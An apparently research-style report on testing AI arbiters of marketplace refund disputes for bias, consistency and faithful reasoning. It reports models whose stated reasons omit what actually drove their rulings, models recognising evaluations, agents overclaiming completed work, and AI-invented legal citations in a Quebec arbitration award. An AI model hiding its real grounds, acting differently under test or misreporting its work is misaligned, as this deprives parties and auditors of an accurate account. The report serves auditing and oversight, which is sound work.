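In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested 11 models on invented decisions in ten fields, including insurance claims and customer service. Swapping names and other demographic details changed 2.2% of decisions on average. Swapping the prestige of a source changed 5.8%, and presenting the same facts more positively or negatively changed 5.0%. In control pairs that differed only in punctuation or a single synonym, about 5% of decisions changed. The average effect of a name was therefore no larger than this control rate, and the effect of prestige was barely above it.

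The averages hide differences between fields. For example, prestige changed 22.6% of investment recommendations. The samples were also small, so although Claude Opus 4.6 changed none of its decisions in 100 demographic swaps, a true rate of about 3% could produce the same result. Prestige is an awkward feature to swap when testing an arbiter, because a report from the manufacturer's service centre may deserve more weight than one from a corner shop.

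*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) tested whether writing style affects the remedies AI systems choose for real American complaints about financial companies. Two models, instructed to keep every fact, rewrote each complaint in 36 styles associated with different ages, places, levels of education and social status. Three AI systems then chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy and a monetary one. On 1,000 complaints set aside for the final test, older, college-educated and higher-status styles did slightly better, but no gap in the rate of monetary awards exceeded half a percentage point. The prompt gave the historical rate of monetary remedies as only 2.6%, which probably helped keep the gaps small.

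Even so, two versions of the same complaint received different decisions about money 2.6–6.3% of the time. Some rewrites may have altered the facts. Two other models checked a sample, and one flagged material changes in 3.3% of it and the other in 11.7%, but decisions still differed among rewrites that neither had flagged. Priest also changed facts that should matter, such as whether the bank had made a documented error, and the systems responded 49 to 387 times more strongly to those changes than to changes in style. Every swap test needs a check like this to catch an arbiter that ignores the record.

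Rewriting every complaint in one plain, polite style removed 94% of GPT-4o-mini's education gap and 87% of its status gap. But it reversed two of another system's gaps and did not make individual decisions more stable. A marketplace that converts both sides' submissions into neutral lists should therefore repeat the swap test afterwards.

An arbiter needs to be tested for impartiality because its explanations can omit biases that affect its decisions. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) found that Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, favoured loan applications written in flawless English by a small but statistically clear margin, yet mentioned language proficiency in only 1% of its reasoning.

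### Which side suffers the mistakes

A swap test cannot show whether an arbiter believes buyers too readily, because nobody can exchange the buyer and the seller and still have the same case. To find that out, several people need to decide a random sample of cases from the record the arbiter had. They should not see its rulings or know what each outcome would cost the marketplace. The tester then calculates two error rates:

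E(seller) = cases the panel gave to sellers and the AI gave to buyers / all cases the panel gave to sellers

E(buyer) = cases the panel gave to buyers and the AI gave to sellers / all cases the panel gave to buyers.

Here is an invented result for 400 cases.

| | AI rules for the seller | AI rules for the buyer | Total | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel rules for the seller | 200 | 50 | 250 | 20% |
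| Panel rules for the buyer | 12 | 138 | 150 | 8% |
| Total | 212 | 188 | 400 | 15.5% |

The AI rules against sellers who should win 2.5 times as often as it rules against buyers who should win. If each claim is for $400, these mistakes cost sellers $20,000 and buyers $4,800. A marketplace could still appear accurate and even-handed by publishing only that the AI matches the panel 84.5% of the time and that buyers win 47% of cases.

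The gap between the error rates is 12 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of

0.12 ± 1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80/250 + 0.08 × 0.92/150),

or about 5 to 19 points. Chance is an unlikely explanation, though the true gap could be less than half the measured one. Some real models have done much worse. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro's gap was about 28 points.

The panel's own mistakes can make an impartial AI look biased. Suppose the AI is right in all 400 cases, sellers deserve to win 250 of them, and the panel errs at random in 10% of each group. The panel then gives sellers 240 cases, and the AI disagrees with 15 of those, or about 6%. It gives buyers 160 cases, and the AI disagrees with 25, or about 16%. The AI would appear biased against buyers only because more sellers deserved to win.

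A second panel deciding the same cases would show roughly how noisy the first panel's decisions are. The tester should also report unanimous and divided cases separately. Dropping the divided cases would make the results cleaner but could hide bias, since VerdictBench's models leaned toward buyers most clearly when the jurors were nearly tied.

### Running the same case again

An arbiter that favours neither side can still treat people unequally if its rulings vary by chance. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) defines stability as the share of runs that give the most common answer. If the camera seller wins 14 of 20 runs, stability is 70%. If the seller's true chance of winning is also 70%, two further runs have a 42% chance of disagreeing (2 × 0.7 × 0.3).

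The researchers gave each of three models 500 hard appeal cases, running each case 20 times on the setting meant to minimise randomness. Claude 3.5 ruled for each party at least once in 10.6% of cases, GPT-4o in 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 in 50.4%. A legal expert reviewed pairs of conflicting answers and found no unsound analysis, only differences in how the models weighed the arguments. A losing party could therefore read such a ruling closely and find no sign that another run would have reversed it.

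Those models are old, and more recent results vary. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged how honestly AI agents had reported 774 pieces of incomplete work. It judged each one eight times and gave the same verdict every time on 91.1% of them. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared 50 pairs of answers ten times each and was consistent across all ten on 80% of the pairs. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), a small test with Thai bar-exam essays, measured how well models agreed with their own earlier grades, where 1 is perfect agreement. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.998 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 0.877.

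Averages can hide this kind of inconsistency. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), 21.2% of individual outcomes changed on an identical rerun, while the overall score moved by only 0.5 to 1.2 points. The two models compared were closely matched, which probably raised the 21.2% figure. Sun and colleagues ran each system five times on 100 cases and called them all stable, but they used Cochran's Q, which compares the accuracy of whole runs, so an arbiter could pass while getting different cases wrong each time.

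Repeat runs also help a tester interpret a swap test. If rerunning the 1,000 cases in their original order changes 50 rulings, much of the 9% flip rate could be due to chance. But random changes should fall about equally in both directions, so they would not explain the 60 to 30 split.

### A test of 65 factors

*LLMs on Trial* (July 2025) applied swaps to criminal sentencing on a much larger scale. The researchers changed one fact at a time in real Chinese judgments, such as the defendant's wealth, the judge's age or whether the court broadcast the trial. The 65 factors had 161 possible values and produced 177,100 versions of the cases. The researchers left out cases where a factor might matter legally, as a defendant's occupation might in a bribery case. Sixteen models then chose sentences.

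The study measured inconsistency as

Σ wₗpₗ / Σ wₗ,

where pₗ is the share of cases in which changing factor l changed the sentence, and wₗ gives more weight to factors with more usable cases. On the least random setting, the average across 15 models was above 15%. This counts any change in the length of a sentence and does not subtract the changes that an identical rerun would have produced, so it is not comparable with a flip rate for refunds.

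To find bias, the researchers checked whether each factor moved sentences consistently in one direction. They made 96 comparisons per model, and at a significance threshold of 10%, about ten would look significant even for an unbiased model. They therefore calculated the chance of getting at least k significant results out of N by luck, with threshold τ:

P = Σ C(N, j) τʲ (1 − τ)ᴺ⁻ʲ, summed over j from k to N.

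Fourteen of the 15 models had more significant results than chance would plausibly explain. Models were generally more lenient toward women where the defendant's sex mattered, and tended to be harsher on people from rural areas where household registration mattered. Earlier research had found both patterns in human courts. Fourteen models also came closer to the real sentences for some groups than for others, which is the sentencing equivalent of unequal error rates.

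Less consistent models showed fewer significant biases, probably because random variation hid them. A platform could therefore make its arbiter look less biased by making it more erratic, which is a good reason to publish consistency alongside bias.

These figures are weak evidence of how an arbiter would handle a $400 refund. Most of the models were small or mid-sized and did not reason at length before answering, and the prison sentences they gave differed from the real ones by more than five years on average. The method is more useful to a marketplace, especially the correction for testing many factors at once.

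### What the tests miss

Changing only a buyer's name leaves other clues to their nationality or income, such as their address, their grammar and the language of a receipt. An arbiter might treat Peter and Mohammed alike but rule against poorer buyers because their phones take blurrier photographs. A tester can change several clues together, but a blurrier photograph also contains less evidence, so with enough changes the two versions are no longer the same case.

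A panel that shares the arbiter's prejudices will mark its prejudiced rulings as correct. This overlap is most likely if the platform recruits the panel from the staff whose past rulings trained the arbiter. Including people chosen by buyers' and sellers' organisations would help. Neither swaps nor a panel that follows the platform's rules will expose a rule that is unfair in itself, such as a three-day deadline.

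A model may also recognise that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked them to say which kind each was. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored from 0.76 to 0.89. Among each commercial developer's models, the newest did best.

A model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they remark on being tested. But the paper describes an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

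The best precaution is to make tests look like ordinary work. When a real claim arrives, the platform can copy it, swap the order of the parties, and run both versions through the live system. Nothing in either version marks it as a test, and only the ruling on the original takes effect.

### Who should test, and what to publish

The platform should run swap and repeat tests whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the rules, since results for one version may not hold for the next. These tests need little besides computing time. A panel takes much more work. If three people each spent 15 minutes on each of 400 cases, they would need 300 hours in total.

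If only the platform tests its arbiter, it can pick easy cases or keep testing until the arbiter passes. An independent auditor should repeat the tests before launch and at intervals afterwards, alongside random audits of live rulings. A regulator or a body representing buyers and sellers, rather than the platform, should appoint the auditor, just as it should appoint an outside provider of arbiters. The auditor needs access to the live system and its prompt. It should draw cases from all claims, keep some of them secret so that the platform cannot tune the arbiter to them, and fix its method of analysis in advance, as Priest did.

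The published results should let a reader redo the arithmetic. For each swap, they should give the number of cases, the changes in each direction and the number of rulings that changed on an identical rerun. For the panel, they should give the four counts behind the error rates and how often the panel's members disagreed. Both sets of results should include the model version, the date, how the auditor chose the cases and any tests the arbiter failed. A breakdown by type of goods would help, because an arbiter could favour sellers of cameras and buyers of clothes yet look balanced overall. Since the case files contain addresses and private messages, the platform would normally publish the counts and let only the auditor see the files.

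## Reasons the parties can check

The camera seller sees only one ruling, unlike an auditor, who can run thousands of cases through the arbiter. If the seller loses, the reasons are their only way to judge whether the arbiter considered their case and whether it made a mistake worth appealing. Reasons also help people outside the dispute. Another seller can learn how the arbiter interprets "sold as seen" before using the phrase, and a buyer who can predict the ruling may settle without filing a claim.

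Each of these uses requires different information in the ruling. To see that the arbiter heard the case, the seller needs the point in dispute and the best argument on each side, with their own stated in a form they recognise. To find an error, they need the facts found, the evidence for each, the rule applied, its source, and the reason their argument failed. The source matters because models can invent authorities, as the citations in one Quebec arbitration award showed. To appeal, they need to know the remedy, the deadline and where to write. Prediction requires no additional information, but the arbiter has to state its reading of the rule generally enough to apply to the next camera.

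### Two rulings on the same camera

Suppose the arbiter orders a refund and sends this.

> We have reviewed everything both parties sent us, and we understand how frustrating this has been. On the evidence as a whole, we find that the camera did not meet the standard a buyer could reasonably expect. Under our policies, the buyer will receive a full refund. We know the seller hoped for a different result, and we thank you both for your patience.

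An arbiter could reuse the same text for a pair of shoes by changing one word. The ruling below has the same outcome, but the seller can check it. The item numbers refer to files that both parties have seen.

> 1. The parties disagree about whether the lens had fungus when it arrived on 3 March, and whether "sold as seen" limits the guarantee.
> 2. The buyer's best argument is that a camera with fungus in the lens does not "work perfectly". The seller's is that the buyer accepted the camera's condition, and that the fungus may have grown after delivery.
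> 3. The lens had fungus on arrival. The buyer's video of 4 March (B2) shows it, together with the serial number from the listing (S1). A repair shop (B4) reports that growth of this size takes weeks. The buyer's test pictures (B3) are soft.
> 4. Clause 4.2 of the guarantee, as it stood on the day of sale, covers an item that does not match a specific statement in the listing. "Works perfectly" is a specific statement about taking pictures.
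> 5. "Sold as seen" does not defeat the claim, because the guarantee has no exception for it and the listing's photographs do not show the fungus.
> 6. The buyer receives $400 after returning the camera.
> 7. Until 24 March, either party can ask a person to review this ruling. A dated photograph showing that the lens was clean when the camera was posted would be new evidence on point 3.

| Part | First ruling | Second ruling | What the seller can do with it |
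|---|---|---|---|
| Point in dispute | Missing | Point 1 | See whether the arbiter understood the reply |
| Each side's best argument | Missing | Point 2 | Object that it left out a stronger one |
| Facts and evidence | "The evidence as a whole" | Point 3 | Open B2 and compare the serial numbers |
| Rule and source | "Our policies" | Point 4 | Read clause 4.2 |
| Why the losing argument failed | Sympathy | Point 5 | Look for an exception the arbiter missed |
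| Remedy | Refund, with no word on the camera | Point 6 | Expect the camera back first |
| Appeal | Missing | Point 7 | Look for the right photograph |

A model can write the second ruling in seconds more than the first, while an employee with a queue of cases might reasonably resent the extra work, so an AI has an advantage here. But the second ruling could also be misleading. The arbiter might have favoured the buyer because the buyer's account came first, then found seven respectable points to support the refund.

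### Plausible reasons and faithful ones

LLMs are good at writing plausible reasons for a ruling, whether or not those reasons produced it. A model that has already announced a refund will tend to give the kind of reasons that usually accompany refunds. The sound but conflicting answers that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme collected suggest that it could have justified a refusal in the same way.

*JPO* (2026) describes a method for training models to predict criminal judgments. At first, a teacher model that had seen the real judgments wrote explanations backwards from the outcome. When the researchers made it reason forwards from the facts, the model it trained predicted sentences better and responded more reliably when a decisive fact changed. An arbiter should also write its findings before its ruling, although that order alone does not ensure that the ruling rests on them.

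The experiment closest to an arbiter's work is in *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026). Six models chose the better of two texts and gave a short reason. The researchers attached invented labels to the texts, such as "old (1950)" and "new (2025)", then swapped them. When the texts were answers to factual questions, the swap changed how often GPT-4o chose the first one by 30 percentage points, yet none of its reasons mentioned the date. When the texts were creative writing, Claude 3 Haiku's rate changed by 71 points, and none of its reasons mentioned the date either.

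Two models mentioned the dates more often. On the factual questions, Gemma 3 did so in 46% of its reasons and Qwen3 in 57%, but their choices still moved by 37 and 32 points. On creative writing, the same models mentioned the dates 0% and 5% of the time. Almost no reasons from any model mentioned the labels for who had written the text, such as "human" or "LLM". In a marketplace, the equivalent of such a label would be a gold badge beside the seller's name. These models are a couple of generations old, and each test used only 100 pairs, but *The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier study of a similar kind, found no acknowledgements.

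Even models that reason at length before answering don't always acknowledge what changed their answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models (models anyone can download) 498 multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a supposedly leaked answer. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it in their reasoning at rates ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. An earlier Anthropic study found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

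The parties to a dispute normally see only the ruling, not this preliminary reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), a second analysis of the same experiment, compares the preliminary reasoning with the final answer in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a hint.

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
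| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scored best at acknowledging hints in its reasoning, but it left them out of its answer in 92.5% of cases. Young searched for keywords such as "professor", which misses paraphrases and can count a passing mention as an admission. Even so, a platform should keep the reasoning along with the ruling and let an auditor read it. If the arbiter considered the buyer's refund history but wrote only about the lens in its ruling, the reasoning may be the only record of that.

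A legal ruling can cite the right rule without depending on it. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) required seven open-weight models to name the authority behind each verdict, and the models named the correct one in 66.7–100% of cases. The researchers then kept the facts the same and changed the legal question. For example, a model might first have to decide whether prison staff breached a detainee's right to privacy by reading his or her medical letters, then whether doing so breached the ban on torture.

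The verdict changed in 30–76.7% of tests on human rights and US Supreme Court cases and in 43.3–50% of tests on confidentiality agreements. Replacing the name of a precedent with "Doe v. Roe" but leaving the text around it unchanged altered the models' choice of legal holding at most 21.7% of the time.

Those figures may overstate the models' faults. The same facts can breach both articles or neither, so an unchanged verdict is sometimes right, and a model can often infer from the surrounding text what a precedent decided. Each comparison also covered only 30 cases. It is safer to conclude that a correct citation is weak evidence that the rule decided the case.

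Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to treating every omission as unfaithful. Any short explanation leaves things out, and a model can describe part of its reasoning truthfully without mentioning a hint. When they sampled 16 explanations per question instead of one, the chance that at least one mentioned a professor's hint rose to nearly 90% for one small model but stayed below 50% for two others. Extra samples barely raised the chance of mentioning hints hidden in metadata or formatting.

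They are right about what "unfaithful" should mean, and human judges leave things out too. But if the arbiter relied partly on a badge or a refund history, the losing seller needed to know that to respond to it, whether the omission made the reasons false or only incomplete.

### Reversing the decisive fact

One way to check an arbiter's stated reasons is to remove the evidence its ruling relied on and run the case again. A stronger check is to reverse the fact the arbiter named as decisive. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), a study of matching patients to clinical trials, calls a system self-faithful if its decision then changes. The score is the flip rate, as in a swap test, but here a changed decision counts as a pass rather than a failure.

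In the camera dispute, the decisive finding is that the lens had fungus on arrival. The tester replaces the buyer's video with one of a clean lens, the test pictures with sharp ones, and the repair shop's report with one that found no fungus. Removing only the video would be a weaker test, because the report and the pictures support the same finding. Someone who knows the rules should confirm that the altered case should be decided the other way. For *JPO*, lawyers edited 500 criminal cases in this way, changing one fact such as the quantity of a drug, and checked whether the charge, the cited article or the sentence changed as the law required.

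The tester has to run the altered case in a new session. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) explains that a model's first answer may bias its second if the model can still see it. The tester should also run a version that only rewords the record, because rewording alone can change a ruling. In one of the human rights tests by Sadhu and colleagues, rewording the question changed 13.8–23.3% of verdicts, compared with 31.0–58.6% for changing the article.

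Here are invented results for two arbiters that gave the same reasons in the camera case.

| Record | Refunds in 20 runs, arbiter A | Refunds in 20 runs, arbiter B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 19 | 19 |
| Reworded | 18 | 18 |
| Lens clean on arrival | 2 | 17 |

Reversing the finding lowers arbiter A's refund rate by 85 percentage points and arbiter B's by 10, and rewording could account for 5 of those 10 points. Arbiter B would have refunded almost any buyer, and the reasons it gave about the video had little effect on its decision.

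Real systems fall well short of arbiter A. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) tested a system that reviews money-laundering alerts. The system scored 0.41 on naming changes that would flip the decision when it used evidence retrieval alone, and 0.58 when an automatic check of this kind was added. A separate score for how well explanations tracked the removal of evidence rose from 0.57 to 0.76. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models were better at naming changes that would alter their own decisions. One style of prompt made the explanations more like a human's but less faithful, so a platform that rewrites its rulings to sound more natural should repeat the test afterwards.

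Passing the test shows that the named fact mattered, but other facts may have mattered too. An arbiter could depend on both the fungus and the seller's badge, and only a swap test would reveal the badge's influence. An arbiter can also fail the test even when the reason it gave was real. If two findings were each enough for a refund, reversing one should change nothing, so the tester has to reverse both. An edit can also change more than the fact being tested. A buyer who claims fungus but sends a video of a clean lens looks dishonest, and the arbiter may refuse the claim for that reason.

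The test does not show whether the arbiter read the rule correctly. It is also hard to run on photographs, since a careless edit may look like fraud to the arbiter. *Position* (2026) suggests training models to make their behaviour match their stated reasons. That seems worth trying, but the auditor should test with kinds of edits that the developers did not use in training.

### Decision playbooks

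Another approach is to limit which reasons the arbiter can give. A decision playbook is a numbered list of detailed rules under the official policy, and each ruling must cite the rules it used. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (Badhe and Tiwari, 2026) presents LEDGER, a system that writes such playbooks from a few hundred decided examples. In each part of the policy, the model checks the exceptions before the violations, and every rule includes a note on when not to apply it.

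A playbook for the camera guarantee might contain these two rules.

| Rule | Result | Do not apply when |
|---|---|---|
| G1 (exception) | Wear visible in the listing's photographs is not a misdescription | The wear stops something the seller promised would work |
| G2 (violation) | A defect that contradicts a specific promise in the listing is a misdescription | The listing disclosed the defect |

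The fungus was not visible, so G1 does not apply, and G2 leads to a refund. A seller who disagrees can argue about G2 instead of guessing what "our policies" meant.

Badhe and Tiwari tested the method on online hate speech and on contract terms that may be unfair under EU consumer law, but not on disputes between two parties. On 350 contract clauses, an 11-rule playbook raised accuracy from 75.1% to 85.7%, correcting 46 errors and introducing 9. On 500 social media posts, the method corrected 79 errors and introduced 37. In a smaller test of implied prejudice, overall accuracy rose, but the model wrongly labelled five of 27 harmless posts about protected groups as hate speech, up from two.

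LEDGER also records how each rule performed on the training examples. One rule about abrasive political posts was right in 30 of the cases that cited it and wrong in 33. The system kept it for revision because it had corrected 16 errors and caused 8. If the platform published this record, someone who lost under that rule would have a good argument for an appeal.

The model itself produces the citations, so, like any other reason it states, they do not prove what caused a decision. Badhe and Tiwari acknowledge this, though they found that editing or removing a rule usually changed the decisions that had cited it. In the clinical trial system, an LLM turns the trial's criteria and the patient's record into formal conditions, and ordinary logic software makes the decision, so the stated logic is always the logic that produced it. The LLM can still get a condition wrong. In the camera example,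 software could apply G2 correctly after a model had wrongly entered "fungus on arrival: yes".

Playbooks reduce flexibility. Suppose the seller left the fungus out of the listing but told the buyer about it in a message before the sale. G2 counts only the listing, so the buyer gets a refund for a fault they knew about. Most people would refuse that claim. The platform could extend the rule to cover messages, but other cases like this will come up, and the more rules there are, the more they overlap.

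Badhe and Tiwari did not measure this loss directly. The closest figure is the share of the model's previously correct answers that became wrong with the playbooks, which was 12% on the social media posts. Their design lets the model fall back on the general policy when no rule fits. A marketplace could also let the arbiter depart from a rule that fits badly, provided it explains why and a person approves the ruling. That seems a good trade for claims of $400.

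### The right to an explanation in Europe

EU law gives some parties a right to reasons. In the leading case, the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her not creditworthy. She asked for "meaningful information about the logic involved", to which the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people subject to certain automated decisions.

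The assessment company had told her that it weighted certain social and demographic data equally, and had given her a score that suggested very good credit. The Austrian court saw clear signs that this information did not match the profile behind the refusal, which makes the explanation unfaithful in this report's terms. The Court of Justice held that the company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied", concisely and intelligibly, so that she could contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor an account of every technical step would meet that requirement.

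The court added that, for profiling of this kind, it could be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. The Court of Justice's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states the same suggestion more generally. The suggestion is close to the decisive-fact test. If an arbiter tells the seller "a dated photograph of a clean lens would have changed this ruling", someone can check that statement.

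The right protects only individuals, not companies, and they have to ask for the information. It covers only decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. A ruling on a $400 guarantee claim arguably has a legal effect, since it settles whether the buyer gets money under a contract, but the judgment did not concern refunds or set a minimum sum.

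A ruling may still fall under the right even if a human signs it. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a law firm's commentary, cites an earlier judgment, *SCHUFA*, in which an automated credit score itself counted as a decision because another company drew "strongly" on it. By analogy, an AI draft that an employee adopts without thinking might also count as a decision.

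Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online services, requires a company that hosts users' content to send a user a statement of reasons, without waiting for a request, when it restricts the user's content or account because the content is illegal or breaks its terms. The statement must give the facts the company relied on, the legal or contractual ground, an explanation of why the content breached it, and how the user can seek redress. It must also disclose any use of automated means in the decision. The duty applies whether a person or an AI decides, and it protects businesses as well as individuals.

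| Marketplace ruling | GDPR explanation, on request | Article 17 statement, sent automatically |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone refuses an individual buyer's refund | Probably | No |
| An employee signs the AI's draft without real review | Possibly | No |
| AI alone makes a company refund a buyer | Not for the company | Probably not |
| The marketplace removes the listing as misleading | If AI alone decides and the effect on an individual is significant | Yes |
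| The marketplace suspends the seller's account over false listings | Same | Yes |

A seller whose listing is removed is entitled to a detailed statement under Article 17, but a buyer who loses $400 over the same listing may have to ask for an explanation and argue about whether the GDPR applies. Article 17 doesn't cover refund disputes because a refund moves money between two users without restricting what either has posted. If the marketplace also froze the seller's payments because the listing broke its terms, the article could apply to the freeze.

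### Whether reasons help fraudsters

Platforms can object that detailed reasons help cheats avoid detection. A buyer who learns that the arbiter rejected a photograph because of a watermark can use a different image generator next time. The objection is fair for detection methods, which often stop working once people know about them.

Most of a reasoned ruling reveals much less. The parties already know clause 4.2, the delivery date and the wording of the listing. Telling a buyer that the video has to show the serial number helps a fraudster only if they can produce a convincing video of that particular camera. It helps an honest buyer more, since they can film the camera.

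Secrecy also protects the platform least against repeat fraudsters, who are its main concern. Someone who files 50 false claims can work out from the results which kinds succeed, such as refund requests below a certain price. A person with one claim who is refused without reasons learns only that they lost.

The platform can therefore keep the detector's settings private but not the finding. It should tell the buyer that the arbiter gave the photograph no weight because it appeared to be altered, and invite other proof. If the buyer disputes this, an independent reviewer can examine the method in confidence. The Court of Justice took a similar approach to trade secrets and other people's data. A company that wants to withhold such information must show it to the regulator or the court, which decides how much the person requesting it may see. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on access.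 A human should review any ruling that rests only on a secret detector before it takes effect, because the losing party cannot check it.

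## Human review of AI-drafted rulings

When a party cannot check a ruling, the usual safeguard is to have a person check it for them. In the camera dispute, a marketplace employee might read the AI's draft, agree that the lens had fungus on arrival, and sign the refund. The buyer and seller then have someone to hold responsible, and in arbitration the signature may make the ruling enforceable. Whether the review makes the ruling more accurate depends on what the employee did before signing, which neither party can see.

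### The Quebec award

*Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec*, decided by the Quebec Superior Court on 22 April 2026, raised the question of whether an arbitrator's signature on an AI-drafted award is enough. *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI*, a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls it the first publicly reported case of a court annulling an arbitral award because of AI-generated reasoning.

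Osman, a company that provides residential care for adults, claimed C$1,225,000 from a public health authority for the period from August 2019 to July 2022, when it had beds available but no residents. The governing agreement allowed 90 days to give notice of a disagreement. The authority gave its final refusal in November 2021, but ARIHQ, the association representing Osman, did not send the notice until August 2024. The parties had to choose an arbitrator from a list of ten. After a half-day hearing, the arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, dismissed the claim as too late.

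Osman and the association asked the court to annul the award. They first argued that the 90-day limit unlawfully shortened the three years that Quebec law allows for such claims. Justice Martin Sheehan rejected this argument because a Quebec court cannot annul an award for an error of law and the province's Court of Appeal had already accepted a similar notice requirement.

Their second argument succeeded. The arbitrator's analysis cited an article that nobody could find, three court decisions whose reference numbers led to unrelated cases, and an arbitration award that did not exist. A real decision with a similar number concerned a deadline in the Labour Code, not one in a contract. The arbitrator cited no other authorities in his own reasoning. Without expert evidence, Sheehan concluded on the balance of probabilities that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and given up reviewing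 the result.

The legal ground was that the arbitrator had not followed the agreed procedure. Parties choose an arbitrator for that person's expertise and integrity, so they can expect that person to decide the case. The arbitrator must also keep deliberations secret. Writing the reasons helps catch mistakes, because a decision-maker often discovers one only when trying to justify a first impression.

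Sheehan also relied on the maxim "he who decides must hear", which follows from the old duty to hear both sides. A party has not really been heard if one person listens and another decides. Osman and the association had withdrawn a separate complaint that the arbitrator denied them a hearing, so the maxim supported the rule against delegation but was not itself the ground for annulment.

The Quebec Superior Court accepted that decision-makers may use research assistants, clerks and translators if they remain responsible for the reasons, and it saw nothing inherently wrong with a reliable AI tool. A court might still uphold an award if the arbitrator used AI minimally or on a minor issue. It would weigh how serious the breach was, how much it damaged the process and whether it affected the outcome.

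The arbitrator later gave a different account, according to Mayer Brown. He told *Global Arbitration Review* that he had written the award himself and then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, which he did not check. If so, the AI supplied the citations but not the decision. Invented citations prove that nobody checked them, but they are weaker evidence of who did the reasoning. The dismissal may have been right, since real case law supported notice requirements of this kind. Osman still has to start again with a new arbitrator, nearly five years after its first request for payment.

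The judgment is less of a threat to a service like the AI Arbitrator, because its parties agree to an AI draft before the case begins. An arbitrator who signed the draft without reading it would still be at risk, because the parties also agreed to human review.

### LaPaglia v. Valve

An American court had a chance to consider the same question but did not decide it. John LaPaglia, a small developer and user of Valve's game marketplace Steam, lost an arbitration against Valve in January 2025. In LaPaglia (2025), *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award*, he asked a federal court in California to set the award aside.

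Reynolds, in *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, summarises LaPaglia's evidence that the arbitrator used AI. The award contained statements about the game Roblox and other companies that were not in the record. The arbitrator had mentioned using ChatGPT for writing and wanting to finish before a trip, and the award came 15 days after the final briefs, over the holidays. A clerk for LaPaglia's lawyers also asked ChatGPT whether AI had written a passage, and it answered that the prose suggested so. Valve replied that nothing showed the arbitrator had used AI to decide or draft the award.

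ChatGPT's opinion is poor evidence that AI wrote the ruling, since people also write awkward prose. The facts from outside the record are more concerning, whoever introduced them, because LaPaglia had no chance to respond to them.

The court dismissed the petition on 9 December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction. Bloomberg Government reported that the case raised no federal question and that the amount in dispute did not meet the $75,000 threshold for the other route into federal court. The loser of a $400 arbitration would fail at the same threshold. The award stands, and Law360's *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025) lists no later ruling. LexisNexis' *US District Court dismisses petition to vacate AAA award* (2026) adds that LaPaglia would have had a hard case even with jurisdiction, because he would have had to prove that the use of AI met one of the few grounds for setting an award aside.

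### What review does to the error rate

Let e be the share of drafts that are wrong, d the share of wrong drafts that reviewers correct, and s the share of good drafts that they spoil. The share of final rulings that are wrong is

W = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)s.

If 8% of drafts are wrong, and reviewers correct half of those but introduce errors into 1% of the correct ones, W is 4% + 0.92%, or about 4.9%. Review therefore reduces the error rate by nearly two fifths.

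The same reviewers become less useful as the AI improves. If only 2% of drafts are wrong, review barely changes the error rate, lowering it to 1.98%. If 1% are wrong, review raises the rate to about 1.5%, because the reviewers now spoil more rulings than they fix. These figures assume that reviewers still fix the same share of wrong drafts and spoil the same share of correct ones. But people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare, so the share they fix would probably fall.

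In some experiments, reviewers did far worse than those in the example. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which the AI's advice was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. They therefore rejected about 28% of the correct advice and 39% of the wrong advice, and at least 36% of their final decisions were wrong, compared with 25% if they had always followed the AI. People reviewing a more reliable system might interfere less, so these rates should not be applied to a marketplace. The experiment does show that reviewers can trust an AI too little as well as too much.

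### Law students and default judgments

The study closest to reviewing a draft ruling is Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*. It concerns debt cases in Los Angeles, where only 6% of defendants respond. Court attorneys check more than a dozen legal requirements in an average of four minutes per case. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented it, such as a debt too old to sue over. Of 92 requests in the sample, six had defects that serious, and the court had not rejected any of them on the requirements the researchers checked, which suggests that courts can approve claims without proper scrutiny even when they don't use AI.

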